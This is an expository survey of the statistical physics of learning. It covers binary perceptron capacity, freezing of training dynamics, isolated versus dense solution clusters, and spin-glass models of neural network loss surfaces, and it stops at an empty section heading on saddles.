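When each weight can only be +1 or −1, the possible weight vectors are the $2^N$ corners of a hypercube, and the weights can't be corrected in small steps. Each random pattern rules out half of the corners on average, so the expected number left after $\alpha N$ patterns is $2^{N(1-\alpha)}$, and the capacity cannot exceed 1. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, calculated the typical number instead of the expected number and found that it drops to zero at $\alpha\approx0.83$.

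They supported this value with a geometric estimate. With continuous weights, the solutions fill a fraction $f$ of the sphere, and $f$ shrinks as patterns are added. The hypercube has $2^N$ corners, so the last corner should leave this region when $f$ is about $2^{-N}$. By Gardner's formulas this happens at $\alpha\approx0.85$, close to the full calculation. Two typical points in the region still have an overlap of only about 0.5 at that density, so the binary solutions disappear while they are still far apart. The overlap between continuous solutions, by contrast, approaches 1 as $\alpha$ nears their capacity.

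Krauth and Mézard derived their prediction with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from spin-glass theory, and it took 37 years to prove. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and Brice Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, showed that it is at most that value. Both results depended on unproved numerical conditions. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions in a computer-assisted proof, which places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

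Krauth and Mézard's equilibrium calculation gives a glass transition only above the capacity. There, as the temperature falls, the system reaches a point where it freezes completely. Its entropy vanishes and the number of errors stops decreasing. Below the capacity, the calculation gives no such transition, but this doesn't rule out frozen dynamics. In the p-spin model, the equilibrium free energy is smooth even at the temperature where the motion freezes.

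One shortcut is to train continuous weights and then keep only their signs. Horner and Bethge estimated that this rounding adds a random error with a variance of about 0.4 to every stability. At $\alpha=0.52$, continuous weights can give all patterns a stability of at least 1, but by this estimate rounding causes several percent of them to be misclassified.

### Horner's theory of freezing

In 1992 Heinz Horner applied dynamical mean-field theory to the binary perceptron. He used it to describe learning by simulated annealing, with a cost that is zero when every pattern is correct and positive otherwise. One unit of time is one presentation of all the patterns, which takes on the order of $N^2$ operations. Any learning that the theory predicts in a finite time can therefore be done in polynomial time.

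Suppose first that the weights have reached equilibrium at some temperature. The theory tracks their motion with $Q(t)$, the overlap between the weights at two moments separated by a time $t$, which corresponds to the correlation $C$ of the p-spin model. The overlap starts at 1, and $1-Q(t)$ measures how much of the accessible weight space the system has explored. At high temperature, $Q$ decays exponentially to a final value $Q_a$, with decay time $t_0$. This value is above zero because some weight vectors fit the patterns better than others, and vectors that fit the same patterns resemble one another. At a freezing temperature $T_f$, the decay time becomes infinite. Below $T_f$, the overlap falls only to a higher value $Q_c$ and stays there, so the weights can no longer reach most of the configurations allowed at equilibrium.

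Freezing can set in continuously or discontinuously. In the continuous case, $Q_c$ separates from $Q_a$ gradually as the temperature falls below $T_f$. In the discontinuous case, $Q_c$ is already well above $Q_a$ at $T_f$. At temperatures slightly above $T_f$, $Q(t)$ then stays on a plateau near $Q_c$ for a while before it drops to $Q_a$. While it is on the plateau, the system explores one of the pieces into which its space will break up below $T_f$. The p-spin model does this near its transition at 0.612, where the plateau is near one half.

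Horner found discontinuous freezing in the binary perceptron at every constraint density. In simulations of limited length, cooling below the freezing temperature $T_f$ hardly reduced the errors, so the error rate at $T_f$ is a reasonable estimate of the lowest error rate annealing can achieve in polynomial time. This rate is lower than the error rate after rounding but positive at every density.

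The equilibrium assumption is a weak point, since training starts from random weights. Horner and Bethge expected the same diverging times from such a start. The p-spin model supports them, because a quench to below its transition does not reach equilibrium in any time that stays finite as $N$ grows. Horner's simulations also support them. Horner (1993), in *Dynamics of learning and generalization in perceptrons with constraints*, compared replica theory and the dynamical theory with simulated annealing. The density that annealing could reach, as a share of the full capacity, depended on the number of weights $N$ and the total learning time $\tau$ only through the ratio $N/\ln\tau$. Doubling the number of weights therefore squares the time needed to reach the same share. If 50 weights took a thousand passes, 100 would take a million and 200 would take a trillion. Annealing reaches the full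 capacity only in times of order $e^N$.

*Dynamics of learning and generalization in a binary perceptron model* (Horner, 1992) covers a milder test than random answers, in which a second perceptron with binary weights, the teacher, supplies the answers. The teacher's own weights are therefore always a perfect solution. Learning still freezes below $\alpha=1.58$, and annealing leaves errors on both the training patterns and new ones. Above 1.58, the same procedure finds the teacher's weights. More examples per weight make this task easier, whereas they can only make the task with random answers harder. Whether learning with binary weights freezes therefore depends, even in this model, on where the answers come from and how many there are.

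### Hidden units and the committee machine

Binary weights make learning combinatorial by definition. Hidden units can make it combinatorial even when the weights are continuous, as in the committee machine. This network divides its $N$ inputs among $K$ perceptrons, each with continuous weights and its own $N/K$ inputs, and outputs their majority vote. A pattern with answer +1 needs only a majority of positive votes, so the learner has to choose which perceptrons will classify it correctly. Finding the best way to assign patterns to perceptrons would require comparing an enormous number of assignments, and a fast algorithm must choose immediately.

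Horner and Bethge first estimated how many patterns a naive algorithm can store with three hidden units. If the units vote at random, a pattern needs no correction with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8, and two with probability 1/8, which averages 5/8 of a correction per pattern. A perceptron can absorb about as many corrections as it has weights, so the three together can absorb about $N$. This gives a limit of $\alpha=8/5=1.6$, below the capacity of a single perceptron with the same number of inputs. With seven hidden units, the same estimate gives 1.25.

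A better rule corrects the perceptron that is closest to changing its vote. Bethge applied the dynamical theory to this rule and found that, for three hidden units, freezing is continuous and begins at $\alpha\approx1.75$. Earlier replica calculations had found that the space of solutions starts to break up at the same density. By the argument used for binary weights, error-free learning in polynomial time should be impossible above it. But three groups had published simulations in which committee machines of this kind learned random patterns at densities between 2 and 2.75. One group, Priel and colleagues, reported a median learning time of only about 25 passes at $\alpha=2$.

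Horner and Bethge traced the contradiction to the definition of success. The simulations had counted a density as learnable if half of the attempts succeeded. They took one set of patterns for a machine with 150 inputs, ran the training 1,000 times at each density with the patterns in a different random order each time, and recorded the fraction $R(t)$ of runs that were still unfinished after $t$ passes. Below 1.75 this fraction fell rapidly to zero. Above 1.75 it fell only as $1/t$ or more slowly. The mean learning time is

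$$\langle t\rangle=\int_0^\infty R(t)\,dt ,$$

which is infinite for such a slow decay, although the median is finite. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the runs finish within 25 passes and that $R$ then falls exactly as $1/t$. One run in eight would still be unfinished after 100 passes and one in 200 after 2,500, and the few unfinished runs would dominate the average. The theory's limit concerns learning that succeeds with certainty in a finite time, while the simulations measured the typical run.

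Horner and Bethge called these simulations preliminary, and they did not average over sets of patterns or vary the size. If their result holds, the freezing limit also matters less in practice. A user who stops each run at the median time and restarts in a new order needs two attempts on average, so a long tail of slow runs need not prevent learning. Binary weights are a more serious obstacle because annealing them leaves errors in the typical run.

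Hidden units do not always cause this difficulty. Horner and Bethge also describe a network in which a fixed first layer spreads small groups of inputs over many hidden units, and only the output unit's weights are trained. Training this network is equivalent to training a simple perceptron with more inputs. With groups of four inputs and 16 hidden units per group, the network can store 7.5 patterns per input, and the perceptron rule reaches this capacity in polynomial time.

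### Isolated solutions

Horner's theory shows that the weights stop exploring but not what the solutions look like. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, supplied the geometry. They imagined drawing one solution at random from all the solutions and counting the others at each distance from it. To do this for a typical solution they used the Franz-Parisi potential, a tool that physicists had developed to study metastable states in the p-spin model. If $p$ is the overlap with the chosen solution, the number of solutions at that overlap grows as $e^{N\mathcal V(p)}$. Integrating their result for small $\epsilon=1-p$ gives, to leading order,

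$$\mathcal V\approx-2C\alpha\sqrt{\epsilon}+\tfrac12\,\epsilon\ln\frac1\epsilon ,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The second term counts the weight vectors at that distance, and the first is the price of satisfying all the patterns. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the square root always wins, so $\mathcal V$ is negative and there are no solutions at all. This holds at every positive $\alpha$. A typical solution therefore has no other solution within a distance proportional to $N$, a property now known as strong freezing.

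The empty zone around each solution widens as the density grows. Huang and Kabashima concluded that an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time gets little guidance towards a solution and will most likely get trapped in one of the far more numerous metastable states, which leave some errors. They offered this as the reason local search slows down at higher densities and the density it can reach decreases as the network grows. Their calculation used the replica method, so its result was an unproven prediction.

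Freezing is less drastic in other hard problems, such as random satisfiability and the colouring of random graphs. Each constraint in these problems involves only a few variables. Freezing begins only when there are enough constraints, and even then only some of the variables freeze. In a perceptron, every pattern involves every weight, so changing a single weight affects all the patterns.

### The proof of strong freezing

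In October 2026, Gong and Li proved the prediction in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. At every positive constraint density there is a $\delta>0$ such that, with probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt N}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions have no other solution within $\delta N$ sign flips. The result holds when the pattern entries are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and unit variance, so they need not be Gaussian or ±1.

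The central estimate starts with one pattern and two weight vectors that differ in $k$ places. Their weighted sums share $N-k$ terms, which typically add up to a number of order $\sqrt N$. The other $k$ terms have opposite signs in the two sums, and their total is of order $\sqrt k$. One vector can satisfy the pattern's constraint while the other violates it only if the shared part is smaller in magnitude than the rest, which has probability of order $\sqrt{k/N}$. For Gaussian patterns and zero margin, the probability is close to $\tfrac2\pi\sqrt{k/N}$.

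All $\alpha N$ patterns have to accept the second vector. The chance of this is at most about $e^{-c\sqrt{Nk}}$, since $\alpha N\sqrt{k/N}=\alpha\sqrt{Nk}$. The number of vectors at distance $k$ is at most $(eN/k)^k$, whose logarithm is $k\ln(eN/k)$. The ratio of this logarithm to $\sqrt{Nk}$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac kN}\,\ln\frac{eN}{k},$$

which tends to zero with $k/N$. Close to a solution, the number of candidates therefore grows too slowly to make up for the chance that each one fails.

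If a neuron with 10,000 weights has learned 5,000 patterns, flipping one weight makes it misclassify a given pattern with a probability of about 0.64 percent, so on average 32 patterns go wrong. If these errors were independent, the chance of having none would be about $e^{-32}$, and the expected number of solutions among all 10,000 single flips would be about $10^{-10}$. By the same rough estimate, the region around a solution that contains no other solutions has a radius of about 0.2 percent of the weights at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.8 percent at $\alpha=0.8$. A distance proportional to $N$ can therefore be a small fraction of the weights and still be far too many for a local search to flip at once.

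The proof is hard mainly because it concerns typical solutions, meaning ones drawn at random. Their probabilities involve dividing by the total number of solutions $Z$, which depends on the same patterns that determine whether the two vectors are solutions. Earlier proofs for a symmetric variant of the model relied on $Z$ staying close to its average. Physicists expect $Z$ to be exponentially smaller than its average in the original perceptron, so the same approach does not work there.

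Gong and Li got round the problem by making the number of patterns random, with a Poisson distribution whose mean is the original number $P$. The numbers of patterns that rule out different sets of weight vectors then become independent. (GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI, proposed this step.) An additional pattern can only remove solutions. It can therefore only raise $1/Z$ and only lower the chance that the second vector survives. By a standard result, the FKG inequality, two quantities that respond in opposite directions to the same independent variables are negatively correlated or uncorrelated, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. After summing over all solutions $Z$ drops out. Returning to a fixed number of patterns costs only a factor $3\sqrt P$, and the expected fraction of solutions with a neighbour within $\delta N$ flips is at most

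$$3\sqrt{P}\;\sum_{k=1}^{\delta N}\binom Nk e^{-c\sqrt{Nk}} .$$

By the comparison above, every term in the sum is tiny.

### The prediction and the algorithms that defy it

If learning froze as this view describes, a network starting from random weights would improve quickly at first and then stall with some training patterns still misclassified. Further improvement would be only logarithmic in training time. Larger networks would do worse at the same constraint density, because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. Simulated annealing on the binary perceptron behaves this way. If large networks with only a few bits per weight did too, nobody could train them to fit their data.

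In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that a fast algorithm based on repeated majority votes can train a binary perceptron without errors at densities below 0.005. This refuted Horner and Bethge's earlier general conclusion that no polynomial algorithm can train one without errors. Li, Schramm and Zhou raised the proven limit to 0.1 in 2025, and *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) raised it to 0.32747, about 39 percent of the capacity.

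Jo and Lee's algorithm sets the weights one at a time. For each weight, it reads the corresponding entry of every pattern and fixes the sign permanently before reading the next entries. It keeps a running sum for every pattern and sets how strongly to push each sum upwards. It then chooses the sign mainly by whether the new entries agree with those pushes. In a final stretch, it gives every pattern whose sum is still too low a push matched to its shortfall. The number of operations is proportional to the number of patterns times the number of weights, about as much work as a single pass through the data. Because the algorithm never revises a weight, it never has to escape from a trap. Jo and Lee also proved that no algorithm of this one-way kind can work above a density of 0.36664.

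Algorithms that can revisit the weights do better in practice, though this is unproven. Stojnic (2025) reports in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* that efficient algorithms of this kind work at densities fairly close to the capacity.

None of this contradicts the theorem of Gong and Li, which concerns nearly all solutions but not every one. Annealing in equilibrium gives equal weight to all solutions, so Horner's theory also describes the typical ones. The solutions it misses may be an exponentially small minority and still be the ones that matter for learning. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, showed that the typical solutions, which are isolated, cannot be found reliably by any algorithm whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. This class includes Kim and Roche's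 algorithm. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with a probability of at most about 0.842. If its probability of finding some solution tends to 1 as the network grows, its probability of finding an isolated one tends to zero. The freezing view is therefore right about almost all solutions of the binary perceptron, but successful algorithms of this class end up at rare solutions that have others nearby.

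## The view that algorithms reach rare, well-connected solutions

Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2015. They agree with the freezing view that typical solutions are isolated, which Gong and Li proved for the binary perceptron in 2026. But they argue that exponentially rare regions of the weight space are dense with solutions and that successful algorithms end up there.

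### Walking away from a solution

By 2015 four heuristic algorithms could train a binary perceptron on random patterns at constraint densities between about 0.69 and 0.75, not far below the capacity of 0.833. Their running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the input. One of them, SBPI, takes the patterns one at a time, gives each weight a few hidden internal states, and updates it using only information available at that weight. A rule this simple should fail if all solutions are isolated.

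Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, examined the solutions that SBPI finds. They started from one such solution, for a perceptron with 1,001 weights at density 0.4, and flipped single weights at random, accepting a flip only if every pattern stayed correct. This walk moved a distance proportional to the number of weights, $N$, whereas a walk from a typical solution could not make even one flip. The estimated number of solutions at such distances from the SBPI solution grew exponentially with $N$.

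### Local entropy

An equilibrium calculation misses these solutions because the most numerous kind dominates every average. Baldassi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to solutions with many neighbours. Let $\mathcal N(W,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from a solution $W$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. Their large-deviation free energy is

$$\mathcal F(d,y)=-\frac{1}{Ny}\Bigl\langle\log\sum_{W}\mathcal N(W,d)^{\,y}\Bigr\rangle ,$$

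where the sum runs over all solutions and the brackets average over the patterns. As $y$ tends to zero, all solutions count equally and the calculation reduces to Huang and Kabashima's. A larger $y$ favours solutions in crowded regions. The local entropy measures how crowded they are:

$$\mathcal S_I(d,y)=\frac1N\bigl\langle\log\mathcal N(W,d)\bigr\rangle=-\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\bigl[y\,\mathcal F(d,y)\bigr],$$

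where the average now also runs over solutions $W$, weighted by $\mathcal N^y$. If $\mathcal S_I$ is positive at all small distances, the region around $W$ contains exponentially many solutions.

Suppose that $e^{0.30N}$ sparse solutions each have $e^{0.02N}$ others at a given distance, and that $e^{0.10N}$ crowded solutions each have $e^{0.25N}$. With equal weights, the crowded solutions have a negligible effect on the average because the sparse ones outnumber them by a factor of $e^{0.20N}$. With the weights $\mathcal N^y$, the sparse solutions contribute $e^{(0.30+0.02y)N}$ and the crowded ones $e^{(0.10+0.25y)N}$, so the crowded ones dominate once $y$ exceeds about 0.87.

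The exponent $y$ cannot be arbitrarily large. The number of solutions $W$ that dominate the sum is $e^{N\mathcal S_E}$, with $\mathcal S_E=-y\mathcal F-y\mathcal S_I$. In the replica calculation, $\mathcal S_E$ becomes negative above a certain $y$, which would mean fewer than one solution, so Baldassi and colleagues used the value of $y$ at which $\mathcal S_E$ is zero.

Baldassi and colleagues found positive local entropy near $d=0$ at every density below capacity. Close to the centre of a dense region, the local entropy curve almost reaches its upper limit, the curve for no patterns, where every weight vector is a solution. When 1 percent of the weights differ, this limit corresponds to $e^{0.056N}$ vectors. The dense core shrinks as the density rises and vanishes at capacity. Up to a density of about 0.77, the local entropy increases steadily with distance. Above that density, the simplest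 form of the replica method gives inconsistent results at intermediate distances, which they took as a sign that one large connected structure breaks into separate pieces. None of these results is rigorous, but an independent numerical estimate around SBPI solutions was well above the prediction for typical solutions and somewhat below the prediction for the densest regions.

The dense regions also affect how well the perceptron handles new inputs. When a teacher perceptron supplies the answers, the teacher's weights are an isolated solution, like other typical solutions. SBPI does not usually find them at low densities. But the solutions it does find make fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions, and their error rate closely matches the one calculated for dense regions.

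### Searching for dense regions

If dense regions are what algorithms can reach, an algorithm that looks for them should do better than one that looks only for low error. For a whole number $y$, the factor $\mathcal N^y$ counts the ways to choose $y$ solutions at the given distance from the same reference point. One can therefore favour dense regions without calculating any entropy, by training $y$ copies of the network together and pulling them towards one another. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, derived several algorithms from the combined cost

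$$\sum_{a=1}^{y}\bigl[E(W^a)+\lambda\,d(W^a,W^\star)\bigr],$$

where $E$ is the training cost of one copy, $d$ is now a distance between weight vectors, and $W^\star$ is the common reference point. The strength $\lambda$ starts low and rises during the run, so the copies first explore widely and then close in on one region. A narrow hole that holds a single solution is of little use to a group of copies that must stay some distance apart.

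The attraction between copies made simulated annealing much faster. With three copies at density 0.3, the number of steps needed to find a solution grew roughly as $0.13\,N^{1.7}$ with the attraction and exponentially without it. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 steps with the attraction and three billion without it. Both versions ran three copies, so the gain comes from the attraction and not from extra computing. The attraction also explains why Horner's exponential times for annealing do not apply to every algorithm that uses random flips and a falling temperature.

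The same change helps stochastic gradient descent. Since binary weights have no slope to follow, the algorithm keeps a hidden continuous value for each weight, computes the slope at the signs of these values, and applies the step to the hidden values. Baldassi and colleagues tested it on a committee machine with 1,605 binary weights and five hidden units. Ordinary descent learned all the patterns up to a density of 0.3, and seven coupled copies reached almost 0.6. At 0.6, half the runs succeeded and the average error was 0.07 percent. Without the noise from small batches, the attraction would collapse all the copies onto one point.

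### Proofs for the binary perceptron

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that a large cluster of solutions exists at low densities, where a cluster is a set of solutions connected by changing one weight at a time without leaving the set. For any $\varepsilon>0$, if the density is low enough, some cluster contains two solutions that differ in at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the weights. An algorithm can find a solution in such a cluster in of order $N^2$ operations.

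Their algorithm first sets a large block of weights arbitrarily. It then fixes the remaining weights in rounds, each by a majority vote among the patterns whose margins are still too low, with fewer patterns voting in each round. At zero margin and a density of 0.0001, the arbitrary block contains about 87 percent of the weights under their choice of constants. One can change this block one weight at a time, rerun the votes after each change, and fill in the steps between successive outputs with further solutions. This gives a chain of solutions that runs from one side of the weight space almost to the other. Every solution in such a cluster has a neighbour one flip away, so these clusters are rare by the theorem of Gong and Li.

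At higher densities, the margin provides a simpler argument. Flipping any single weight of an isolated solution must push at least one pattern below the required margin, but one flip changes a pattern's stability by only about $2/\sqrt N$. An isolated solution must therefore satisfy at least one pattern only barely, as Gong and colleagues proved. Jo and Lee's one-way algorithm instead leaves every pattern above the required margin by an amount that does not shrink as $N$ grows. In a large perceptron, flipping any single weight of the algorithm's output therefore gives another solution. This holds at all densities up to 0.327, including those where no one has proved that a cluster spans the whole weight space.

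Gong and colleagues reached a more general conclusion by assuming only that the algorithm is stable. To define this, they mix the patterns $G$ with a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise $G'$:

$$\widetilde G=\sqrt{1-\eta}\,G+\sqrt{\eta}\,G' ,$$

where $\eta$ tends to zero as the network grows, but more slowly than $(\log N)/N$. An algorithm is stable if, with probability tending to 1, its outputs for $G$ and $\widetilde G$ differ by a Euclidean distance much smaller than $\sqrt N$. For binary outputs this means that only a vanishing fraction of the weights change sign. Besides Kim and Roche's algorithm, the class includes any whose outputs are polynomials in the pattern entries of degree well below $N/\log N$. Gong and colleagues expect several other known algorithms to be stable but have not proved it.

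The proof considers a small ball around the output for $G$. If the algorithm finds isolated solutions for both $G$ and $\widetilde G$, stability puts the second solution inside the ball, and isolation makes it the only solution of $\widetilde G$ there. The ball is then divided into two parts, each with a reasonable chance of containing a solution. All the weight vectors in the ball are similar, so if one satisfies every pattern, another is more likely to do so as well. A solution in one part therefore doesn't make a solution in the other less likely. If the ball contains an isolated solution with probability $s$, it contains at least two solutions with probability at least $2s^2/9$. These two events cannot occur together, so $2s^2/9 \le 1-s$, which gives the limit of 0.842 on $s$.

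The theorem that reliable stable algorithms output atypical solutions confirms half of the 2015 picture, at least for Gaussian patterns. But a solution counts as atypical here if even one other solution differs from it in only a small fraction of the weights. The theorem does not prove that the solution lies in a region with exponentially many others.

### The overlap gap property

Do the dense regions also determine where efficient algorithms fail? The main tool for proving such limits is the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, two solutions can be very similar or very different, but their overlap never falls in some intermediate range, say between 0.6 and 0.8. Proofs require the same gap between solutions for different but correlated sets of patterns. If the patterns change gradually until they are unrelated to the original ones, a stable algorithm's output also changes gradually,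 and its overlap with the first output falls from 1 to a low value. At some point the overlap must enter the forbidden range, so the algorithm cannot have succeeded at every step.

Strong freezing does not produce such a gap because it concerns almost all solutions, while a gap must hold for every pair, and the dense regions contain pairs at all small distances. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the resulting conjecture that the densest regions form one connected structure below a density of about 0.77, and that above it they break apart, a gap opens, and learning becomes hard for every efficient algorithm. The best heuristic reaches a density of 0.75, which is consistent with this conjecture.

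They also describe supporting evidence from a network with a fixed random first layer and trainable binary weights in the second, which learns from a teacher. When the number of patterns is fixed, adding weights first makes an exact fit possible, and the dense clusters merge only after more weights are added. None of the algorithms tested could fit the data before the clusters merged. These tests cover only a few algorithms, and Abbe and colleagues list as their first open question whether the disappearance of the large connected cluster sets the limit for efficient algorithms. Li, Schramm and Zhou caution in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) that the gap between the densities where solutions exist and those where efficient algorithms work might close with further study.

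This caution is justified because Gaussian elimination solves random systems of linear equations in binary variables even when their solutions are frozen. Gong and colleagues also point to optimisation problems that are easy to solve despite having the overlap gap property. A gap rules out particular types of algorithm, but other types may still succeed.

The exact limits proved so far also apply to restricted classes of algorithms. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) studied algorithms whose output changes by at most a constant, independent of $N$, times the change in the patterns. This class includes many gradient-based methods, such as Langevin dynamics. For any bounded, continuous cost per pattern, they determined the best total cost these algorithms can reach. Their proof of the limit uses a branching version of the overlap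 gap property, which considers trees of solutions instead of pairs. Where these algorithms succeed, the solutions include a densely branching tree, so the result supports the link between dense regions and success. But the result concerns the average cost, and a network can come arbitrarily close to the best average while still getting a few patterns wrong.

The best heuristics, which can revise weights, reach about twice the density that Jo and Lee's limit allows for one-way algorithms. The gap between the one-way limit and the storage capacity nearly disappears when the required margin $\kappa$ is large, because both approach $2/(\pi\kappa^2)$.

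### Continuous weights and wide flat minima

The evidence is weaker for deep networks with continuous weights, the kind engineers mostly train. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) finds the same mixture of isolated solutions and rare dense regions when each weight can take several discrete values. Because the results depended only weakly on the number of values per weight, Baldassi and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that a similar account holds for conventional networks. They also trained multilayer networks with binary weights to classify every training image correctly in a standard set of handwritten digits. As they moved the weights away from a solution, the density of solutions fell and the error on new images rose.

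With continuous weights one can no longer count solutions, so the local entropy becomes an integral over nearby weights:

$$\Phi(w)=\log\int e^{-\beta\mathcal L(w')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w'\rVert^2}\,dw' .$$

Local entropy is large in wide, flat minima, where the loss $\mathcal L$ stays low over a large area. Its gradient is $\gamma(\langle w'\rangle-w)$, where $\langle w'\rangle$ is an average of nearby weights that gives more weight to those with low loss. Following this gradient moves the network towards the middle of a low-loss region. Chaudhari and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Entropy-SGD* (2017), estimating the average with short runs of Langevin dynamics.

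Elastic averaging, an earlier method for spreading the training of deep networks over several computers, also couples copies of a network by pulling them towards a common reference. It reduced training and test error and sped up training, but Baldassi and colleagues acknowledge that its other features, such as momentum, make it hard to tell how much the coupling contributed.

Dinh and colleagues raised a basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the network's outputs. But the curvature of the loss along the outgoing weights grows a hundredfold, and the curvature along the incoming weights falls by the same factor. Rescaling can therefore make a minimum look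 as sharp as one likes without changing the function the network computes, so flatness measured this way cannot by itself explain good performance.

One reply is to use a measure of flatness that rescaling cannot change, for instance by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size or by fixing the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. Another is that gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squared lengths of a rectified unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors constant, so training from balanced initial weights does not drift to the lopsided settings in the objection. Flatness can therefore still be measured, but different measures can rank the same two minima differently.

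A more serious difficulty is that networks with continuous weights may not need rare regions, just as the single neuron with continuous weights learns without them. A low test error in a flat minimum is also weak evidence about trapping, because large networks usually fit their training data with ordinary descent. To extend the argument from binary weights to deep networks, one would have to show that a deep network's typical low-loss weights are hard to reach and that training succeeds by reaching rare ones.

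## The view that most local minima are nearly as good as the best

Training could also succeed in a landscape full of traps, provided that nearly all the traps lie close to the lowest loss. In this explanation, gradient descent stops where a glass would stop and does not need to find rare regions. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) proposed it to explain why training became more reliable as networks grew. Training was unreliable for the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s, but researchers later found that repeated runs of larger networks gave very similar performance, even though the loss has many local minima.

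### From a network to a spin glass

The derivation begins with an exact formula for a network of rectified linear units. Since each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, the network's output is a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. With $H$ layers of weights, $d$ inputs and $\gamma$ paths from each input, the output is

$$Y = q\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma} X_{ij}\,A_{ij}\prod_{k=1}^{H} w_{ij}^{(k)} .$$

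Here $X_{ij}$ is the value of input $i$, the product contains the $H$ weights along the path, and $q$ is a constant. The factor $A_{ij}$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 25 units and one output has $H=3$, 3,150 weights and 62,500 paths.

Choromanska and colleagues then simplified this formula until it became the energy of a spin glass. They first assumed that every path is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the inputs, so averaging replaces each $A_{ij}$ with $\rho$. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which units are active, and one inactive unit switches off every path through it.

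Next they treated the $X_{ij}$ as independent Gaussian numbers, one for each path, although all the paths from one pixel carry the same value. In the example, this assumption replaces 100 pixel values with 62,500 unrelated numbers, which become the couplings of the glass.

A path still takes one weight from each layer, whereas in the p-spin model any group of $p$ spins interacts. Two further assumptions remove this difference. The redundancy assumption is that a network with far fewer distinct weight values would classify almost all inputs the same way. The uniformity assumption is that these values occur evenly across the connections, so every ordered product of $H$ of them appears equally often. The number of distinct values is then set to $\Lambda$, the $H$-th root of the number of paths. In the example, $\Lambda$ is about 40, so a network with 3,150 weights becomes a glass with 40 spins.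 Choromanska and colleagues supported the redundancy assumption by citing evidence that up to 95 percent of a large network's weights are redundant. In their own test, restricting each weight to three values reduced accuracy by less than 2.5 percent.

A spherical constraint then fixes the sum of the squared weights. The last step makes the loss linear in the output. For the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yY)$ with correct label $y=\pm1$, they replaced the maximum by a random switch independent of $Y$. Apart from constants, this leaves

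$$\mathcal L(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1 .$$

This is the spherical p-spin model with $p$ equal to the depth $H$ and energies $\sqrt2$ times as large as in the earlier convention.

### The band of minima

With the loss in this form, Choromanska and colleagues could apply theorems from *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, 2010). In a large system, stationary points with any fixed number of downhill directions almost certainly all lie between the lowest energy and the threshold energy. Above the threshold, all stationary points are saddles, and their number of downhill directions grows without limit as the system grows.

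For $p=3$, in the earlier units, the band runs from $-1.172$ to $-1.155$ per spin. According to the formulas of Auffinger and colleagues, its lowest part, up to about $-1.169$, contains only minima. Saddles with one downhill direction can appear above that, followed by saddles with two at higher energies, and so on.

Choromanska and colleagues concluded that descent easily passes the high saddles and gets trapped near the threshold, among minima only slightly worse than the best. Reaching the lowest loss would take exponentially long. They didn't see this as a drawback, because the lowest training loss often comes with overfitting, meaning poor performance on new data.

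How good these minima are depends on the depth. For $p=3$ the threshold is about 1.5 percent above the lowest energy, but the same formulas give about 11 percent for 10 layers and 27 percent for 100. Adding units to each layer makes the runs end closer to one another but does not narrow this gap, because both edges of the band grow in proportion to $\Lambda$. The theory therefore explains the consistent results of large networks better than the good results of very deep ones.

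To test this view, Choromanska and colleagues simulated glasses with 25 to 500 spins and ran stochastic gradient descent from 1,000 random points for each size. Small glasses often ended in poor minima. As the glasses grew, the final energies clustered more tightly around the threshold. They compared these results with 1,000 networks trained for 200 passes through a set of handwritten digit images, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The networks had one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units. Their test losses also varied less as the networks grew, even after rescaling to remove the trend in the average. At the final weights, only about 1 percent of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, which supports the claim that searching for the lowest training loss has little benefit.

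The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the theory concerns training loss and the paper compares distributions of test loss. Also, a network with one hidden layer has $H=2$, which corresponds to the spherical model with $p=2$. That model has no band of inferior minima, since its only minima are two opposite points at the lowest energy. The experiment shows that large networks train consistently, but many other landscapes would also allow this.

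### Saddles as the obstacle

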